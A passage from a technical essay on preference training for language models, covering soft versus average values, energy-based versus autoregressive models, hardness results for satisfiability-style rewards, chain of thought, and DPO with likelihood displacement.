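Average values recover most of the available improvement here. They would also be the right values if the policy chose one token and the reference model wrote everything after it. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) defines the value of a partial response as this average, the expected reward if the base model completes it. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024) uses the same definition and presents the resulting policy as a solution to the KL-regularised problem. Zhou and colleagues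 object that this policy doesn't solve that problem in general, because the policy chooses the later tokens too. They prove that in some simple cases guidance by average values fails to maximise reward or to stay close to the reference model.

The hospital note shows how large the error can become. The average value is 0.5 after "Michael" and 0.9 after "Robert", but there is little reason to avoid "Michael" if the policy can correct the closing name. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target distribution opens with "Robert" 55% of the time. Using average values raises this to 97%, because the small $\beta$ turns a difference of 0.4 in average reward into a factor of $e^4 \approx 55$ in the odds. The resulting policy almost stops using "Michael", although it would close the note correctly after either name. This loss of diversity comes from using average values, not from the target distribution.

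For a right-or-wrong reward, the mistake of exponentiating the average reward directly is easy to correct. If $p(s)$ is the reference model's chance of success from a context $s$, then $e^{V(s)/\beta} = 1 + p(s)\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$. The average reward is $p(s)$ itself, so it is enough to compute the soft value $V(s)$. With continuous rewards, two contexts can have the same average reward but different soft values. The one whose rewards vary more may have the higher soft value, because the policy can favour its good continuations.

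Existing experiments don't clearly show how much this matters in practice. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that guidance by soft values gave higher accuracy at a lower divergence than the two methods based on averages. But their method also collects new training data as the policy improves and uses a different loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the soft value.

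### Why local improvements don't add up

Both shortcuts in the table fall short for the same reason. Each multiplies the reference probability of a token by $e^{f(s,y_t)/\beta}$, where $f$ is some local score, and then divides by a local normaliser $Z_s$ so that the probabilities at that context add up to one. For the last-token policy, the local score is zero until the end and then equals the reward. For the other, it is the advantage, which is the average value after a token minus the average value before it. In both cases, the local scores along a response add up to its reward, apart from a constant. The probability of a complete response is therefore

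$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{\prod_{t} Z_{s_t}}$$

where $s_t$ is the context before token $t$. The numerator is what the target requires. The denominator is the trouble, because it can differ between responses, whereas the target divides all responses to a prompt by the same $Z(x)$. Zhang derives this formula for advantages and concludes that the token-level targets multiply to the response-level target only if the accumulated normalisers are the same for every response.

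In the example, the product of the normalisers differs between responses. For the last-token policy, it is 1 for responses that open with a and 6 for those that open with b, which divides the odds of opening with b by 6, from the target's 1.5 to 0.25. With average values, the products are 1.15 and 2.08, so the odds fall by a factor of only 1.81, to 0.83. The normaliser after b is large because the next step improves a lot on the reference model. Dividing by it removes the credit that the opening token should have received for making that improvement possible.

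If the local score is the change in soft value, every local normaliser equals one, so their product is also one. The product of the next-token probabilities can also match the target distribution without soft values. This happens if the text has a fixed length, the reward is a sum of one term per position, and the reference model chooses each token independently. Early tokens then don't affect the reward available from later ones, and using average rewards in place of soft values gives the exact target. This case is rare because most judgments of text depend on how its parts fit together.

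Average values can still be useful for training despite the mismatch. Zhang builds a training method, KLPO, around advantages, partly because an ordinary finished response provides an unbiased estimate of an average value. A soft value requires an average of exponentials, which a few very good continuations can dominate when $\beta$ is small. A developer may reasonably prefer the target that is easier to estimate, but a perfect fit to it won't maximise the sequence-level objective with the same reference model and $\beta$.

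Soft values match the sequence-level target only when the policy's choices are the sole source of randomness. Plain text generation meets this condition, but an agent that calls outside tools may not. Zhang gives a counterexample in which the model has one possible action and a fair coin then decides whether the reward is 0 or 1, so every policy has an expected reward of 0.5. Applying the sequence-level formula at $\beta = 1$ would give a value of 0.62 and raise the chance of success to 0.73, which no policy can achieve. The correct recursion takes an ordinary average over the tool's outputs and a soft average only over the model's own tokens.

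### Translating between scores and logits

A language model gives each token in the vocabulary an unnormalised score, called a logit. To get next-token probabilities, it exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results. Blondel and colleagues use the recursion to translate between these logits and the scores of an energy-based model. They set $\beta = 1$ and leave out the reference model at first, then show in an appendix that including it changes only the weights in the average.

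Suppose that $r(s,y)$ is the part of the reward that arrives when the model writes token $y$ in context $s$. Any sequence-level reward fits this description, since all of it can arrive with the end-of-sequence token. The matching logits are

$$q(s,y) = r(s,y) + V_q(s,y), \qquad V_q(s) = \log \sum_{j} e^{q(s,j)}$$

where $V_q(s,y)$ is the value of the context after appending $y$, and is absent when $y$ ends the response. Each logit thus contains the immediate reward plus the soft value of everything that could follow. Subtracting the second part recovers the reward, $r(s,y) = q(s,y) - V_q(s,y)$. Blondel and colleagues prove that this is a bijection: each function $r$ corresponds to exactly one function $q$, and the two models give every response the same probability.

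Going from scores to logits takes far more computation than going from logits to scores. Scoring a response from its logits requires summing $V$ numbers at each of $T$ positions, which takes on the order of $VT$ operations. The recovered rewards add up to the response's log-probability plus a constant for the prompt, so any language model is already an energy-based model whose energy is minus the log-probability. Going from scores to logits takes on the order of $V^T$ operations, as many as computing the partition function. With a vocabulary of 8 and responses of 4 tokens, $VT$ is 32 and $V^T$ is 4,096.

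Backward recursion can often compute sums of this kind efficiently. In a hidden Markov model, an older kind of sequence model, many different histories lead to the same state, so the computer can calculate one value and use it for all of them. If only the previous token matters, the recursion takes on the order of $TV^2$ operations. Blondel and colleagues explain why this efficiency is lost for a language model with a long context. Every distinct beginning is its own state, so histories never merge and the recursion has to visit the whole tree of possible sequences.

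Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe an autoregressive model, which writes each token from those before it, as a way of avoiding this computation. The exact next-token probability contains a sum over all unwritten tokens, and the network outputs a learned number instead of performing that sum. Dai and Du compare this with predicting a missing token when all the others, including the later ones, are visible. An energy function gives that probability exactly after scoring $V$ complete texts, because there are no unwritten tokens to sum over. The exact next-token probability therefore takes more computation because the rest of the response is still open.

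### Examples that already contain the sum

Developers train language models without computing $V^T$ terms, and a second theorem from Blondel and colleagues explains why they can. Suppose a developer fits an energy-based model and an autoregressive model to the same pairs of prompts and responses by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model of each kind that gives the observed responses the highest probability. Then the lowest achievable losses are equal, and the bijection turns the best energy function into the best logits. The result covers teacher forcing, the usual way of training a language model, in which the model predicts each token of a real text from the real tokens before it.

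With no restriction on the functions, both kinds of model can represent every distribution, so the theorem is less surprising than it may sound. But it explains why learning from samples of the target avoids the computationally demanding sum over continuations. Suppose someone had 1,000 responses drawn from the target in the running example. About 600 would open with b, and counting them would give approximately the right first-token probability without any soft values. The samples already reflect what follows each opening because they are complete responses.

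A reward function comes with no such examples. The developer can score any response, but the responses available at the start come from the reference model, and only 20% of those begin with b. The developer still has to estimate how much better the continuations after b can be, by repeated sampling or with a separate network. The equal-minima theorem is therefore a better reason to imitate good text than to expect a reward to be easy to turn into a policy.

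### How errors in the logits add up

A trained network only approximates the right logits $q^*$. If no logit is off by more than $\varepsilon$, Blondel and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) \le 2T\varepsilon$$

for responses of at most $T$ tokens, and the same bound holds for the divergence in the other direction. The proof takes one token at a time. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the logits changes the score of the chosen token by at most $\varepsilon$ and the logarithm of the local normaliser by at most another $\varepsilon$. The divergence between complete responses is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, which gives the factor of $T$. Since a policy's shortfall on the training objective is $\beta$ times its divergence from the target, the shortfall is at most $2T\beta\varepsilon$.

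This guarantee is weak for long responses. An error of 0.01 at each of 1,000 tokens allows a divergence of up to 20. For small errors, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, improves the bound at each step from $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon^2/2$, which lowers the total from 20 to 0.05. In the running example, the largest logit error from using average values is 0.59. With $T = 2$, the original bound is 2.4, the sharper bound is 0.35, and the actual divergence is 0.044.

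Both versions depend on the largest error in any context. Training doesn't control errors in contexts that never come up, although the proof needs only an average over the contexts that occur while a model writes. A harder question is whether a network can make the errors small at all. Blondel and colleagues cite a theorem that a causal Transformer, the usual left-to-right network, can approximate the right logits as closely as desired. But the theorem requires the network's internal vectors to grow with the size of the vocabulary, which practical models with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens avoid. It also doesn't show that training will find such a network.

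### Tests on very small models

Blondel and colleagues checked the theory on models small enough for exact calculation. One setting had a vocabulary of 8 tokens and sequences of length 4. The other had 4 tokens and sequences of length 8, for 65,536 possible sequences. The energy-based model was a Transformer that attended to the whole sequence at once and output one score. The autoregressive model was a causal Transformer of similar design. The smaller networks had 3,633 parameters and the larger ones 76,609.

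Both kinds of model reached the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training. The autoregressive model was slightly less sensitive to the learning rate. The sums of its raw logits along each sequence did not match the energy model's scores, but the logits did match after the translation, except on data that put nearly all the probability on one sequence. On that data, the two distributions still converged but the logits stayed far apart, because large changes in the logits hardly affect a probability that is almost 1.

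These experiments confirm the algebra and show that small networks can reach the common minimum on such data. They don't test the case that matters most for preferences, where a rule is easy to check in a finished text but hard to anticipate while writing it, like the matching names in the hospital note. The data came from two general-purpose distributions over all sequences, and neither was designed to have such a rule. Some rules of this kind provably have no efficient next-token form under standard assumptions.

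Blondel and colleagues note that their equivalence holds only in function space, where a model is in effect a table with a separate entry for every context and token. In practice, the scorer can be a network that reads the finished response in both directions, while the policy has to be causal. Its logits must both represent the immediate reward and summarise the value of all possible futures, using only the text so far. The paper leaves open how much harder it is to learn $q$ than $R$, and how much it would help to let a model write out intermediate reasoning first.

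### Whether next-token training is short-sighted

In 2024, Bachmann and Nagarajan argued that teacher forcing prevents models from learning to plan. Their test case is a star-shaped graph with several paths leading out from a central node. The model receives the list of edges and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Only the token for the first step is difficult, because every later node follows from the one before it. Trained models picked a first step at random and then followed that path correctly to its end, so with $d$ paths they were right $1/d$ of the time.

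Blondel and colleagues reply that the objective's minimum already includes the value of the future. They attribute the failure to not reaching that minimum, rather than to the objective itself, either because optimisation stops short or because the network can't represent the solution. The star graph supports their defence of the objective, because the shortcut isn't a minimum of the training loss. With five paths, guessing gives an expected loss of $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ at the first step, compared with zero for a model that finds the right path.

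But this doesn't show that ordinary training will find the minimum. During teacher forcing, the model sees the correct first node when it predicts the second, so only the first node in each example trains it to search, and the later tokens train it to follow edges. The plain-language summary that Blondel and colleagues wrote for ICML 2026 concludes that a model that learns to predict the next word perfectly acts as if it had planned its whole response in advance. The theorem supports this only for perfect prediction, and Bachmann and Nagarajan's objection concerns models that predict imperfectly.

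Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the shortcut after the initial training. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, left accuracy at $1/d$ or lower. Their method, which keeps the original model and trains a separate network to predict the rewards that follow a partial response, reached near-perfect accuracy. Controlled decoding, which uses average values, did about as well. So a network that sees only the text so far can learn which first step leads to the goal, if it is trained directly to do so.

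Changing the original training can help too. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) let a model run several extra steps on its internal states before committing to certain tokens, and trained those steps to predict the tokens that actually came next. This clearly outperformed ordinary next-token training on mazes, Sudoku and a reasoning task called ProsQA. The result fits Blondel and colleagues' view that the usual objective permits planning, but it also supports the practical side of the criticism, because ordinary training had left much of that planning unlearned.

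## Preferences that are easy to check and hard to generate

Every sequence-level reward has a matching set of next-token probabilities, but for some rewards, a policy needs far longer to compute those probabilities than it takes to compute the reward. The standard example is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables in a Boolean formula makes the whole formula true.

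### A formula in the prompt

Suppose the prompt contains a formula and the response is a string of digits, one per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The reward is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, give this small formula:

$$(A_1 \lor \lnot A_2 \lor A_3) \land (A_1 \lor \lnot A_4)$$

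The first bracket is true if $A_1$ is true, $A_2$ is false, or $A_3$ is true. The second is true if $A_1$ is true or $A_4$ is false. Checking a response such as 1101 takes one pass over the formula.

Suppose the reference model samples each digit independently, with 0 and 1 equally likely. If the response starts with 1, both brackets are true, so all eight completions earn the reward. If it starts with 0, $A_4$ must be 0 and three of the four settings of $A_2$ and $A_3$ satisfy the brackets, so three of the eight completions earn the reward. The filtered model, which is the target distribution as $\beta$ approaches zero, therefore starts with 1 with probability $8/11 \approx 0.73$. At $\beta = 1$ the probability is 0.62, which also depends on the counts 8 and 3.

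So the policy needs to know, before it writes anything, how many satisfying completions each first digit leaves. Four variables have 16 assignments, but 100 variables have about $10^{30}$, and no known shortcut works for every formula. An exact policy would itself be a way of counting. If a share $p$ of the assignments to $m$ variables satisfies the formula, the target gives a response $y$ the probability

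$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{2^{-m}\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{1 + p\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

Anyone who could compute this probability for a single response could solve for $p$ and multiply by $2^m$ to get the number of solutions.

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that efficient algorithms can solve, and NP is the class for which they can check a proposed solution. SAT is NP-complete, so an efficient method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Computer scientists generally believe no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Counting the solutions to a SAT instance is #P-hard ("sharp-P-hard") and at least as difficult as deciding whether any exist.

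### What training cannot precompute

A trained network has billions of parameters, and training might store enough in them to make the next-token computation fast. Lin and colleagues allow for this by letting the number of parameters grow polynomially with the length of the text and putting no limit on the data or computation used to produce them. They require only that the finished model compute each next-token probability in polynomial time. They assume NP ⊄ P/poly, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm solves SAT, even with the help of a stored string of polynomial length for each input length. The trained parameters correspond to that string. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but researchers widely believe it too.

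One example is a distribution over texts that consist of a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. The proof reduces SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula has a solution, to a question about the probability of one token. It adds a new variable in front and forms a larger formula, "the new variable is false, or the original formula holds". The larger formula always has a solution in which the new variable is false, but it has one in which the new variable is true only if the original formula has a solution. A model with the right probabilities would therefore give 1 a probability above zero as the first digit of the assignment exactly when the original formula has a solution.

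Lin and colleagues also prove stronger versions of this result. No efficient autoregressive model of moderate size gives positive probability to all the valid texts and no others. If such a model gives positive probability to all valid texts, as ordinary language models do, it must also give some invalid text at least as much probability as a valid one of comparable length. For some distributions, no such model can approximate every next-token probability to within a constant factor, even if the computation can use random numbers and every text has positive probability.

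This is consistent with the approximation theorem for causal Transformers that Blondel and colleagues cite. A large enough network always exists for texts of limited length, since it could store an answer for every possible beginning. But for some rewards, its size has to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

An energy-based model has no trouble representing the same distribution, because its score only has to check the assignment against the formula. Lin and colleagues compare four kinds of model by what each one gives up:

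| Kind of model | Moderate size | Fast scoring | Fast sampling | Sets of valid texts it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | yes | yes | yes | some, but not all, of those that are easy to check |
| Energy-based | yes | yes | no | all that are easy to check |
| Autoregressive with hidden tokens | yes | no | yes | all in NP, including some that are hard to check |
| Lookup table | no | yes | yes | any |

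The energy-based model represents the preference correctly but moves the difficulty to sampling. A fast sampler for the filtered distribution would produce a satisfying assignment for any formula that has one, which would solve SAT. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) compares this shift to one in 1990s linguistics, when Optimality Theory replaced complicated step-by-step procedures for producing word forms with simpler descriptions of what makes a form good. Lin and colleagues list finding the best form under that theory as NP-hard.

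In their experiments, energy-based models trained from scratch predicted held-out text worse than comparable autoregressive models. They also tested a hybrid that multiplies a pretrained language model's probability by the exponential of a learned score, which is the same form as the target distribution $\pi^*$. The hybrid did slightly better than the autoregressive model alone on all three datasets.

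### Hard checkers and hard models

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for filtered models in general. If P ≠ NP, then for some autoregressive model and checker that both run in polynomial time, no polynomial-time autoregressive model can match the filtered distribution, or even its support (the set of texts with positive probability).

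In the proof, the formula is part of the generated text. The base model writes formulas followed by candidate assignments, and the checker keeps the texts in which the assignment satisfies the formula. The filtered model therefore assigns probability zero to every unsatisfiable formula. If a fast autoregressive version existed, anyone could solve SAT by checking whether it gave a formula probability zero. The weaker assumption is enough here because the theorem concerns one fixed algorithm for texts of every length, which fairly describes a trained network.

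The point about support matters less for training with a KL penalty, because at any positive $\beta$ the target distribution gives nonzero probability to every response that the reference model can produce. The counting argument for the formula in the prompt still applies, because it doesn't depend on any response having zero probability.

In both proofs the checker contains the hard problem, and the base model can just produce coin flips. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) puts the hard problem inside the model instead. Its model writes $m$ random bits and tests them against a built-in formula. If the bits satisfy the formula, the model stops. Otherwise it writes one of two filler tokens at random and then stops. Each satisfying assignment therefore produces one text with probability $2^{-m}$, and each failing assignment produces two texts with probability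 $2^{-m-1}$ each. We could tell from the most probable text, the mode, whether the formula has a solution, so finding the mode is NP-hard.

With the same model, a condition on text length is easy to check but hard to impose. The texts of exactly $m+1$ tokens, counting the end-of-sequence token, are the ones with satisfying assignments. Their total probability is the number of solutions divided by $2^m$, so computing it is #P-hard. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives a more familiar example: computing the probability that a text ends in the word "love" requires summing over every text that ends that way.

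Pachet and Roy's theorems concern a method that has to work for every model in a broad class, since each formula gives a different model. They don't show that any particular trained model is hard to condition. A fixed opening is easy to impose on any model, because generation can start from it. If the model has a limited number of internal states, a backward recursion can also impose an exact length. Pachet and Roy suggest that the hardness explains why language models often miss a requested syllable count by one. The failures are consistent with that, but a model that is bad at counting syllables would also fail this way.

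### Label bias

An older argument for scoring whole sequences concerns normalisation rather than computational hardness. A locally normalised model, whose probabilities add up to one at every step, has to divide all the probability of a partial text among its continuations. Even if they all turn out badly, it can't move any of that probability to a different opening. This limitation, called label bias, is why the policy that changes only the last token in the four-response example can't give "ba" more than 0.2, however large the reward. A globally normalised model normalises only once, over whole sequences, using the partition function, so a good ending raises the probability of the opening that led to it.

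*Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (Andor, Alberti and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a tagging problem. The input "a b c" should get the tags "A B C", and "a b e" should get "A D E". Suppose a locally normalised model chooses each tag after seeing only the letters up to that point. After "a b", the two inputs look the same, and the model's probabilities for B and D add up to at most one, so the probabilities of the two correct answers also add up to at most one. A globally normalised model with the same limited view can give both answers a probability close to one, because the score of the last tag depends on whether the last letter is c or e, and that score reweights the whole sequence. Letting the local model see one letter ahead solves this case, but any fixed amount of lookahead fails if the run of b's is long enough. In the paper's parsing experiments, the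 local model lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy without lookahead, while the global model without lookahead was almost as accurate as the paper's best system.

This gap in expressive power disappears when the model has the entire input before it starts. A language model answering a prompt has the whole prompt and every token it has already written, so the chain rule applies in full. Soft values let the weight of an earlier choice account for later evidence in advance, although that evidence still can't lower the weight afterward. The original problem remains when part of the input arrives late, as in live translation. A similar problem occurs when the policy fails to account for later evidence, either because the soft value is too hard to compute or because the policy didn't learn it in training.

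Kim and colleagues illustrate this failure with a text that must not contain the word "malaria". Blocking the word when it would appear satisfies the rule but leaves openings about mosquitoes and rising risk as common as before. The filtered model makes those openings rarer because they often lead to the forbidden word. In a test where 30-token texts had to include "amazing", Kim and colleagues tried a sampler that forced the word into the last position if it hadn't yet appeared. The filtered model's KL divergence from this sampler was 6.06, compared with 0.63 from their own method, which trains a policy to anticipate the word and discards texts that still lack it.

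*Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) uses an example with three training sentences such as "Tom likes tea" to argue that label bias also affects models with no input. If the model has access to the full history, any label bias must come from how it learns.

Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, identify one such problem. Beam search keeps a few of the best partial outputs at each step and drops the rest. If developers train a locally normalised model through this search, it can't lower the probabilities of all the continuations of a bad partial output, because those probabilities must add up to one. Some of these continuations then take places in the beam from better candidates. Global normalisation improved results in their experiments, especially in machine translation, where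 the number of possible outputs is very large. They note that exact search would remove the problem, and ordinary sampling from a language model doesn't use a beam.

### Typical text and good approximations

The complexity results are about worst cases. Lin and colleagues don't know whether most easily checked sets of texts cause the difficulty or only some do, and they link this to open questions about how hard NP-complete problems are on average. In their survey of the field, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) call connecting such results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge. The theorems rule out a method that works for every checkable reward. They don't suggest that keeping a patient's name consistent is hard, since the policy only has to remember the name. But hard cases also occur outside artificial formulas. For example, a prompt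 could give the product of two very large primes and ask for the factors. One multiplication checks the answer, but no known method for ordinary computers finds the factors quickly.

Approximation also works better than the theorems might suggest, because the theorems require accuracy after every possible beginning, including very unlikely ones. If one random assignment in ten satisfies the formula, a few thousand samples are enough to estimate how many solutions each first digit leaves. Rare solutions are harder, and then $\beta$ matters a great deal. If a formula has 100 variables and a single solution, the coin-flipping reference model writes that solution with probability $2^{-100}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the reward multiplies the solution's odds by about 22,000, but its probability is still almost zero, so a policy that keeps flipping coins is nearly optimal.

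The solution gets half of the target's probability only when $\beta$ falls to about 0.014. At $\beta = 0.001$, the solution gets nearly all of it. Coin-flipping then scores about 0 on the training objective, compared with a best possible score of 0.93. Approximation is therefore a good answer when acceptable responses are fairly common or the penalty is heavy. It fails when developers want something the reference model almost never writes, which is also when they have the most to gain from training.

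### Reasoning before the answer

Current language models often write intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Each extra token gives the model another pass through the network, with everything it has written so far as input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this adds to what a Transformer can compute. A Transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, a small class that covers what circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute. Under standard conjectures, this excludes some easy problems, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. If the number of intermediate tokens can grow polynomially with the length of the input, the Transformer can solve exactly the problems in P.

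In the proof, each intermediate token records one step of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. To take the next step, the Transformer adds up the earlier movements to find the machine's position on the tape. It then finds the last time the machine was there and reads the symbol written then. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and slightly unusual normalisation, and it doesn't show that training would produce the required parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

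Reasoning can therefore help with preferences whose next-token probabilities can be computed in polynomial time but not in a single pass. Reasoning doesn't make SAT easy, because polynomially many passes still take only polynomial time. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites the hardness of some next tokens to argue for diffusion models, which revise many positions of a text over several passes. But under Lin and colleagues' assumption, no polynomial-time diffusion model can reliably solve every formula given in a prompt either.

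Hidden tokens can do more when the text doesn't have to start from a given problem. A model could first write a hidden assignment, then write only formulas that the assignment satisfies, each followed by a copy of the assignment. It would give positive probability to exactly the valid texts in Kim and colleagues' proof without having to decide whether a given formula has a solution. This method requires choosing the solution before the problem, so it doesn't work when a user supplies the formula in the prompt. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden tokens placed after the visible text add no power.

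Hidden reasoning tokens also make a final answer harder to score, because its probability is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it. That sum can be as hard to compute as a partition function. Training can avoid it by treating the reasoning as part of the response, since the joint probability of the reasoning and the answer is still a product of next-token probabilities.

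## Learning preferences in a separate scorer or in the policy itself

A developer can fit a reward model to comparisons and then train a policy against it, or use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to fit the policy's own probabilities to the comparisons. Both methods can start from the same language model and use the same Bradley–Terry loss, so at the fitting stage they differ only in how they compute the reward.

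The standard explicit reward model is a network with one small layer, the linear head, on top. The head is a learned list of weights $u$ that turns the network's state after the last token, the hidden representation $h(x,y)$, into the score $u \cdot h(x,y)$. Computing this score doesn't use next-token probabilities.

### Inverting the formula for the target

DPO gets its reward from the formula for the target distribution. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

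$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The formula also works in reverse, giving any policy $\pi$ an implicit reward of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that $\pi$ is the optimal policy for this reward, provided that $\pi$ never produces a response that the reference model cannot. If $\pi$ is also optimal for another reward, the two rewards differ only by a constant for each prompt.

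Nobody can compute the constant $\beta \log Z(x)$, but it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, leaving the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

In the four-response example with $\beta = 1$, the target makes "ba" 5.5 times as likely as the reference model does and every other response half as likely. The implicit rewards are therefore $\ln 5.5 \approx 1.70$ and $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. They differ by $\ln 11$, as the original rewards do. Adding $\log Z = \ln 2$ to each recovers the original rewards.

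Each training pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model, and no sampling. The two models are identical at the start, so both implicit rewards are zero. Each training step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The push weakens as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, and at a gap of 2 it is about a quarter as strong as at the start.

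### The reward as a sum over tokens

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its implicit reward is a sum:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $s_t$ is again the context before token $t$. For the target policy, each term is the change in soft value that the token brings. In the example, the opening b contributes $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and the a after it contributes $\ln(11/6) \approx 0.61$, although the original reward paid nothing for b on its own.

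Rafailov and colleagues prove that a sum over tokens can express a preference about the whole text. Their proof uses a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every context. Adding $\Phi(s, y_t) - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each token changes neither the optimal policy nor any comparison between two responses to the same prompt. The added terms cancel along each response except for $\Phi$ at the end, which is zero, and $\Phi$ at the prompt, which both responses share. Choosing the soft value as $\Phi$ turns any reward into the implicit reward of its optimal policy, up to a constant for the prompt.

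They also show that the policy's logits are optimal soft Q-values. In reinforcement learning, a Q-value is the total reward an agent can expect after taking a given action and then acting optimally. Here it is

$$Q(s, y_t) = \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s) + V(s, y_t)$$

and dividing it by $\beta$ gives the logit. This is the same correspondence as Blondel and colleagues' translation between scores and logits, with the reference model included. Developers already use the separate terms of the sum as rewards for intermediate steps, as *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes, but the algebra alone doesn't make a learned term accurate.

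### What the comparisons leave open

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that fitting a scorer and then optimising a policy against it gives the same result as DPO under three assumptions: the scorers cover exactly the same reward functions as the policies' implicit rewards, every optimisation reaches its optimum, and the policy network can represent the solution. The theorem holds for a dataset of any size, but a finite dataset usually allows many optimal solutions, and a real training run reaches only one of them.

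Suppose people compare only "ba" with "bb" in the four-response example, and prefer "ba" 11 times out of 12. Then every policy that makes "ba" 11 times as likely as "bb" minimizes the DPO loss. The target does this with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.05. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.055 and 0.005, and almost always starts with "a", has the same loss.

An explicit reward model learns the same gap of $\ln 11$ from these comparisons, but its scores for "aa" and "ab" depend on how it generalises. If it gives them the same score as "bb", the second stage of training leads to the target, because the KL penalty in that stage covers every response the policy might generate. In DPO, $\beta$ only scales the log-ratios of responses in the comparisons, so the other probabilities depend on how the policy network generalises.

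Real datasets often contain only one judgment per pair, which makes the problem worse. If "ba" wins its only comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap is optimal at any $\beta$. Swamy and colleagues cite a proof that methods of this kind need comparisons covering more of the possible responses than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does. However, they report that adding such a penalty to DPO narrows the performance difference but doesn't remove it.

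### When preferred responses become less likely

In the example with one compared pair, the second policy generates "ba" with probability 0.055, down from 0.10 in the reference model, even though its loss is as low as it can be. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for this drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss falls during training.

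The objective makes part of the fall unavoidable. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average implicit reward over the reference model's own responses is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. It is $-0.45$ for the target in the four-response example. Developers commonly fine-tune the model on the preferred responses before DPO, so the reference model's responses resemble the preferred ones, and the average probability of the preferred responses has to fall too. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped this step, the implicit rewards of the preferred responses stayed above zero. Whether the fall is harmful depends on which responses gain the lost probability.

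To study this in a simple setting, Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and both answers were one token long. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but harmless variants such as lowercase "yes" mostly replaced it.

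Their explanation starts from how a model computes a token's logit, which is the inner product of the token's stored vector with the hidden representation of the context. A DPO step moves that representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens have similar meanings, much of what their vectors have in common cancels. The remaining direction may align better with a third token's vector than with the preferred token's, even if the third token has the opposite meaning.

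For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden representations at every position of both responses. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat responses ranked by GPT-4. As predicted, the higher a group's similarity score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell. The edit distance between the two texts did not predict these falls.

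Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two responses to each request, and used DPO to favour refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so most pairs were similar. Training on them lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding an ordinary fine-tuning term did. Displacement may be mostly harmless in general chat training, where DPO has often worked well. Fitting a separate reward model can't cause displacement because it doesn't change the policy's probabilities, though later training against that reward model might go wrong in other ways.

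### Ranking unfamiliar responses

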